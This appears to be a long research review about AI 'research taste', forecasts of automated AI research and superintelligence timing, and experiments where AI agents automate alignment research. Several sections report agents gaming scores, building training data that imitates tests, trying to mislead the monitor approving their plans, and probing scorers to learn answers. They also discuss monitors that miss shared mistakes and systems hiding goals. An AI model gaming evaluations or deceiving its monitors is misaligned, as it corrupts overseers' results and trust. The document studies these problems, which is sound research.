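- For taste to double, software has to become about 16 times as efficient, because 2 to the power 1/0.248 is about 16.
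- Each further percentage gain then takes 16^0.315, or 2.4, times as much research effort.
- Taste has only doubled, so the next doubling takes 2.4/2, or 1.2, times as long as the last.

Progress from taste alone therefore slows down in the central case. If *m* is greater than *β*, each doubling takes less time than the one before, until the software approaches its limits. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, and it occurred in 38% of the simulations that used Lifland's inputs.

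The gap between human researchers affects *m*. The model estimates how many standard deviations AI moves up the human range as its effective computing power grows, and each standard deviation is worth more when the range is wider. The table shows how the central case changes if only the human gap changes.

| Taste of a top researcher (median = 1) | Time for each doubling of taste, relative to the one before |
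|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 |

A modest error in the human gap can therefore change whether AI progress speeds up or slows down.

Taste has less effect on when AI takes over research than on what happens afterwards. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, which measures AI capabilities, doesn't model taste separately from engineering, but still finds the AI Futures Model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification. In the AI Futures Model, however, the time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI's taste improves.

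### Where the human gap comes from

The original estimate came from an informal survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the company's best person and one where everyone was as good as its median person. The median of eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version, with a factor of 3.25 due to choosing better experiments. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed an overall factor of 4.

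Eight friends are a very small sample, and none of them had seen either company. They were also comparing people who had already passed a demanding hiring process, so the gap across the whole field is probably wider (an effect called range restriction). Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide.

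The survey answer also strongly affects predictions about AI that is better than any human. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast included an AI researcher two further gaps above the best human. They squared 3.25 to get about 10, which raised their estimate of the research speed-up from 25 times to 250. If the true gap were 2, the same step would have multiplied the speed-up by only 4.

This method assumes that each additional standard deviation of skill multiplies research taste by the same factor, at any skill level. In a later survey of 12 people, steps near the top of the human range seemed about as valuable as those lower down, which gives the assumption some support among humans. The survey can't show whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have 50 times the median researcher's taste, as the method implies. The forecasters say that some of the model's inputs rest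 on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### What TasteVal's trend changes

TasteVal's compute multiplier is a measurement that can replace one of these guesses. Each run uses a single processor, so an AI with a multiplier of 2 reaches the expert's score in half the time. That speedup is close to what "taste" means in the AI Futures Model.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026 implied about 8 points per doubling. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own figure into the model and ran 10,000 simulations:

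| | Kokotajlo's inputs | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

A simulation shows why the change is so large. If better taste and harder ideas exactly balance at 8 points per doubling, and the first doubling takes a year, four doublings take 48 months. At 4.6 points, each doubling takes about three quarters as long as the one before, so four take 33 months.

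Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They depend on three assumptions about taste:

- It improves as fast, per index point, in real AI development as on TasteVal's small tasks with quick, clear scores.
- The trend since December 2025 continues for as long as the simulations run.
- The skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to solve, improve at the same rate.

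The last assumption looks doubtful, since most models did no better than guessing when they judged AI safety proposals in the *TASTE* study. If problem choice improves more slowly, the new figures are too high.

The trend is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 points that Kokotajlo's inputs implied. Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points, and the models' final results have not clearly improved faster since. But AI companies may not yet be training directly for taste, and it could improve faster once they do.

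Jaffe and Sherburn also used their figure in a model by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI progress sustains itself if each index point raises research effort by more than about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated a rise of about 9%, without counting taste. TasteVal's trend adds about 16% per point to the effective computing power for experiments. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, this addition is enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, it is enough only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments take no more than about 30% of spending.

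### Does high pay mean high skill?

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salary differences as a reason to believe that researchers vary greatly in skill. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, puts annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoc and over $30 million for a star AI researcher. Stars earn more than ten times as much as most colleagues at the same company.

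Small differences in skill can produce large differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires first that one person's work can reach a large market, and second that several slightly worse people are a poor substitute for the best one. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but few people remember who came second. US wages fit the first condition. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers, who each serve one client at a time, is 1.4.

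AI research meets both conditions. A single improvement can reach almost a billion ChatGPT users, and a company can't make up for poor choices of experiment by hiring more people, because it doesn't have enough computers to test all their ideas. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they find the same two insights.

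The star in this example is only 1.5 times as good as the very good researcher. But if the star's extra insight raises a company's annual revenue of $50 billion by 0.1%, it is worth $50 million a year, so the company could sensibly pay the star tens of millions more.

Pay also reflects more than taste. Star researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Companies that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may also pay a lot for a small advantage. Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI.

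Epoch AI's argument shows that a large pay gap doesn't require a large skill gap, but the skill gap could still be large. Pay can also understate differences between researchers, as it did in the laboratories Shockley studied. The superstar effect weakens one argument for a large gap between human researchers, but it doesn't contradict the AI Futures Model's figure of 3.7, which is already far below the pay gaps at AI companies. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality directly.

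### Can papers or citations fill the gap?

Studies of scientists offer far more data than a survey of eight friends, and they suggest much larger differences. Within narrow fields, Bertolotti and colleagues found that professors at the 90th percentile were 29 times as productive as those at the 10th. That ratio is only an upper bound on the difference in taste, but if it did measure taste, and taste were lognormally distributed, each standard deviation would multiply taste by 3.7. The AI Futures Model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has only 3.7 times the median taste. With the larger differences, that researcher would have almost 60 times the median taste, and the model would predict explosive progress.

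Counts of papers are even less suitable, because they don't account for how many experiments a scientist ran. Suppose one laboratory runs 300 experiments and publishes 12 papers, while another runs 50 and publishes four. The first publishes three times as much, but the second gets twice as many papers per experiment. A forecaster who used paper counts would wrongly rank the first laboratory higher. This is a realistic worry, since much of the extra output at prestigious universities comes from larger research groups.

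Citations are at least some evidence of a paper's value to other researchers. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity for that reason, expecting it to favour methods that many later projects could use. But the paper warns that citation velocity may instead reflect the authors' prestige or their access to computing power. It also covers only published papers, most of which report successes. Avoiding experiments that will fail is a large part of using computers efficiently, and citations don't measure how well researchers do this.

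Only about three experts have attempted each TasteVal task so far, too few to show how much better the best researchers are than typical ones. TasteVal could measure this gap directly if many more experts attempted the same tasks. At roughly $9,000 per expert run, having 50 researchers each attempt all eight tasks would cost about $3.6 million, a fraction of what one star researcher earns in a year.

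## Do the findings help in building AI systems for alignment research?

Whether the findings help depends on the kind of alignment research. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes three kinds that differ in how easily anyone can check whether the work succeeded.

| Kind of work | Example | Can anyone check success? |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Finding a training method that raises a model's score on an honesty test | Usually, with the test |
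| Conceptual research | Deciding whether that test captures honesty at all | Rarely; people must judge the argument |
| Direct work | Removing examples that teach dishonesty from one model's training data | Partly; tests cover only some of the model's behaviour |

Cotton-Barratt counts designing tests as conceptual work, although today the same people usually do both the conceptual and the empirical work. He expects AI systems that can automate AI research in general to automate empirical alignment research too, so he sees no need to hurry that automation. Deciding which scores those systems should try to raise would then become more valuable.

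### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents empirical work that is unusually easy to check. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure. For each one they picked a small open model that did badly on three to five of those tests. Four agents surveyed the literature, and then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would fix the model. Each copy repeated these steps for up to 48 hours:

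1. It reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches for new papers and ranks a few ideas.
2. It writes a short paper about the best idea before it has any results, so it can't change its reasons afterwards.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
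5. A separate program scores the trained model, and all five agents can see the score and the code.

A method's score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closes on each test. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives 40%. A method that fails to improve even one test scores zero. These are the best scores:

| Failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
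| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (helping with a harmful request in disguise) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% |

The agents had been trying to raise these scores, so results on other tests are better evidence. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues ran further checks on whichever leading method did best on that hidden test. It still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Another AI model also held conversations designed to provoke the failure, and it rated the trained models safer in almost every comparison. When agents worked on only one test, their gains did not carry over to others.

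Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that the methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Their check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In the abstract of the first version, they described the methods as preserving general capability. They changed this to "largely preserving" in a later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

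### Agents against experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. These researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, which the team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check on other abilities.

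Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and got credit for the best. Picking the method with the best of many noisy scores also makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. That is small beside the 57-point gap on jailbreaks, but more than half of the 14-point gap on sycophancy.

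The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that agents can search through methods far more cheaply than people can. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

The team then tested whether human ideas make good starting points. In 30 runs, agents began with one of the human ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups ended with similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

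This doesn't show that human knowledge was useless, because both groups read a survey of published research, and people had chosen the failures, tests and rules. Agents could also drop the human idea once something else clearly worked better. When agents get a score within an hour or so, they can quickly move away from a poor starting point, so the starting point matters less than it would for a scientist beginning a three-year project.

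### Cheating

An AI monitor read the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed that agents cheated in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that approved its plans (some attempts did more than one). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and the team excluded all 39.

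The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and served as the monitor that confirmed the cases. Models often share mistakes, so the monitor may have failed to flag behavior that the agents also treated as acceptable. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued its reward more aggressively could do more damage.

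### Weak teachers and strong students

Some of the same researchers had run an earlier experiment, in April 2026, on a problem that nobody had solved. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as a stand-in for the people and a larger one as a stand-in for the advanced AI. The small model labels examples, often wrongly, and the larger one has to learn from those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

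$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 80% with correct labels and 75% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

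The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents changed one answer at a time, on the questions they were least sure of, and learned the correct answers by seeing whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours.

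Results on new tasks are more trustworthy. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect the cause was their simple way of reading the model's preferences, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

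### When variety helped

Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions. These agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline. The agents that reached 0.97 had each received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. This fits the finding that machine-learning agents win fewer medals when their ideas are alike, though the comparison covers only two teams of nine.

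In the August study, variety made no clear difference. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods that agents tried were versions of one published approach. Across the ten failures, scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or fell slightly. One likely reason is that the literature already contained good remedies for these failures, so there was less to gain by looking elsewhere. The August agents also used a newer model and began with a shared survey, and these differences could matter just as much.

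Requiring agents to be original had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches that accepted a method only if an AI judge found it novel enough. The novel methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the main tests. But in the conversations designed to provoke failures, they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

In early trials by Wen and colleagues, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence from idea to full experiment did worse than agents that planned their own work. The freer agents often ran a small test of an idea's main assumption before a full experiment. They could also persist after a failed run by reading its training records, finding a fault in the settings and trying again, whereas a search guided only by scores might have abandoned the whole approach. Dunbar's biologists likewise suspected their methods before their theories. Wen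 and colleagues' observations came from developing the agents, not from controlled comparisons.

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible for problems like this one, where a computer can score each attempt, but volume doesn't help someone who has 800 arguments and no way to tell which are sound.

### Work on a particular model

Direct alignment work can use the same kind of search. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This setup is closer to how companies might use such agents, since each generation of AI could help align the next. The agent tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment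 training.

The two figures are less comparable than they look. The agent was trying to improve its result on the audit that produced the 65%, and that audit covered only ten failures. The early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally receive. The team did reject data that made the model refuse harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested, so the agent couldn't improve its result by causing either problem.

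Cotton-Barratt imagines a more ambitious form of direct work, in which an AI system reflects on its own training and helps decide what it should learn. A system that cared about being aligned could then use its full intelligence to become more aligned. The difficulty is knowing that it cares enough at the start, since a system with bad aims might use the same freedom to preserve them.

### Errors that reviewers miss

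Agents could also mislead people unintentionally. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) considers what happens when agents take on tasks that are hard to verify and where human judgement is systematically wrong. It focuses on the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be pursuing a hidden goal. If agents help to write this assessment and the estimate is wrong, a company could confidently release a dangerous system, even if every agent was doing its best.

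Their argument begins with the fact that nobody can safely measure the thing that matters. A company can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. Human researchers make mistakes in this too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to spot:

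- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review carefully.
- Copies of one model share training and therefore tend to share mistakes.
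- Some future arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

The first reason can outweigh an improvement in overall accuracy. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. A human report with eight obvious errors and two subtle ones would still contain 2.6 errors on average after review. An agent's report with only four errors, all of them subtle, would still contain 3.6.

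Shared mistakes matter most when someone combines many results. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a hidden goal, and ten papers each test it and find nothing wrong. A safe system passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a hidden goal passes 45% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a system with a hidden goal passes as often as a safe one. The chance of a hidden goal is then about 9%, and 90 more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. Someone who treated the results as independent would be far too confident that the system is safe, even if every paper reported its result correctly.

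Other sciences have survived serious mistakes because later experiments exposed them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment research can't count on this, because a mistake may not come to light until a dangerous system is released.

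This argument carries less weight if dangerous systems would first fail in small, visible ways, because researchers could learn from those failures as other scientists do. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but doubt that this will last. Their evidence about present systems is also indirect. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but researchers caught that cheating, so the test doesn't show how much cheating researchers miss. The *TASTE* study better supports the claim that human approval is a weak guide, because its experienced safety researchers hardly agreed on which of two proposals was better.

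Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could try to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim while a person judges the point they disagree on. Some of these judgements would still be hard, and there is no good method yet for combining answers whose errors are related.

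### Does the field avoid its central problems?

People may already favour alignment work that is easy to check. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of the field works on problems where progress is possible rather than those most likely to decide whether advanced AI is safe. His first explanation is selection. A newcomer who takes on a central problem may correctly conclude that she has no way to start on it, and then leave or lose her funding. Another who picks an easier problem has results to show after a few months and stays.

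This could change a field even if its members started out with good intentions. Suppose 50 of 100 newcomers choose central problems, and after a year 10% of that group have results, compared with 80% of the others. If only people with results stay, the share working on central problems falls from 50% to 11% (5 of 45).

Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from a problem when they can't see where to begin, and then find reasons to work on something else. He would recruit people with about the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says can often see a way to start. His evidence is mostly his own conversations with researchers, and he assumes that the field has chosen the wrong problems.

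Other researchers have made several replies:

- Theorists disagree about which problems are central, so many of those who insist on working only on central problems must be working on the wrong ones.
- Long chains of abstract reasoning tend to go wrong without regular tests against reality. Some critics think the field's worst mistake was to wait too long before experimenting on real models.
- Work that looks superficial can turn out to be central. Many academics once dismissed the idea of simply making language models larger.
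- Wentworth blames university student groups for the field's recruits, but only about a fifth of the participants in recent rounds of one large training programme were undergraduates.

The selection argument resembles the finding that biomedical scientists mostly repeat known combinations of chemicals because new ones are riskier. It is sound, but it doesn't establish that the neglected problems are the right ones to work on. People who leave a problem after months without progress rarely publish what they tried, so others can't learn whether the problem was impossible or just hard.

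Agents could worsen the imbalance, since they speed up work that has a score much more than work that doesn't. They could also correct it. Wen and colleagues point out that the time people spend on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier ones, and giving the well-specified problems to agents would free that time. Agents also record their failed attempts automatically, which would make it easier to see why an approach was abandoned.

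### What predicts success among alignment researchers?

The most detailed data come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced AI safety researchers. MATS (2026) compared applications from several rounds with mentors' later ratings and with publications.

Scores on a timed coding test predicted which applicants MATS admitted, but not how highly mentors rated them. Across three rounds, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, according to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* Among the fellows, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS considers this significant evidence against using the test in selection.

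But mentors rated only the people who got in, and those people had been selected partly for their coding. This range restriction could hide or even reverse a real benefit of coding skill, as it can with GRE scores among admitted students. So although the test can't rank the people MATS admitted, MATS might still do worse if it ignored coding when choosing among all applicants.

The application features together predicted mentors' ratings only moderately well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, education, test scores, reported skills and (in the later two rounds) reviewers' scores explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three rounds. Each figure comes from fewer than 70 people, and in samples that small, even useless information would seem to explain some of the variation. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three rounds.

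The ratings are also imperfect. Mentors separately scored fellows' research skill, knowledge of the subject, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but one general impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in their scores. A mentor who likes a fellow may rate them highly on everything.

Publications don't depend on a mentor's opinion in the same way. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, reviewers' scores for an applicant's earlier publications were the best predictor of later publications in the two most recent rounds. Scientists in general show the same pattern. But Wentworth distrusts publishing as a measure of success, since a researcher can publish steadily on easy problems.

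MATS tried to measure research taste directly by asking 393 applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The test predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant about as well as the overall application score did. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should work better than using either alone. Nobody has yet compared the test scores with how well people did once they started.

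The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on the test averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. The flagged group is small, and some of its members may have been good candidates anyway, but the scores suggest that an AI system can write answers that look like excellent taste. To measure taste in agents, a developer would need a test that depends on results.

### Which habits suit which kind of work?

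For empirical research that can be scored quickly, the most useful finding about human researchers is that more attempts bring more successes, provided the attempts differ. The weak-to-strong experiment gives some direct support for starting in different directions. Builders also need to measure how much scores vary by chance before believing an improvement, as the best experts did in TasteVal. Most of the cheating in the August study exploited that variation. More attempts don't make an accepted result more likely to be real, as the earlier example of an imperfect checker showed.

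Direct work can use many attempts while a model is in development, but the decision to release it is made only once. Direct work therefore calls for more checking of odd results, of the kind Dunbar saw in laboratories. An agent that audits training data could spend its extra time on the few examples it can't explain.

Conceptual research depends more on problem choice and criticism. The biologists Dunbar studied reached a new theory when colleagues questioned an assumption everyone had shared. An agent can criticise its own argument, but a second copy of the same model is likely to share its assumptions, so the critic should be a different model or a person. Knowing when to stop is also harder, because months without progress are weak evidence about whether a conceptual problem is solvable. An agent could write down at the start the conditions under which it would give up, and a person could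 enforce them.

These suggestions for conceptual work rest on observations of a few laboratories, but builders could test them. Bowkis and colleagues propose practice tasks that experts can check and ordinary reviewers can't, and research projects that finished after the agent's training data ended. They also suggest asking one team to hide errors in a set of papers while another tries to find them with an agent's help. A builder could give half the agents a separate critic and the other half the same computing time without one, then count how many hidden errors each group finds.
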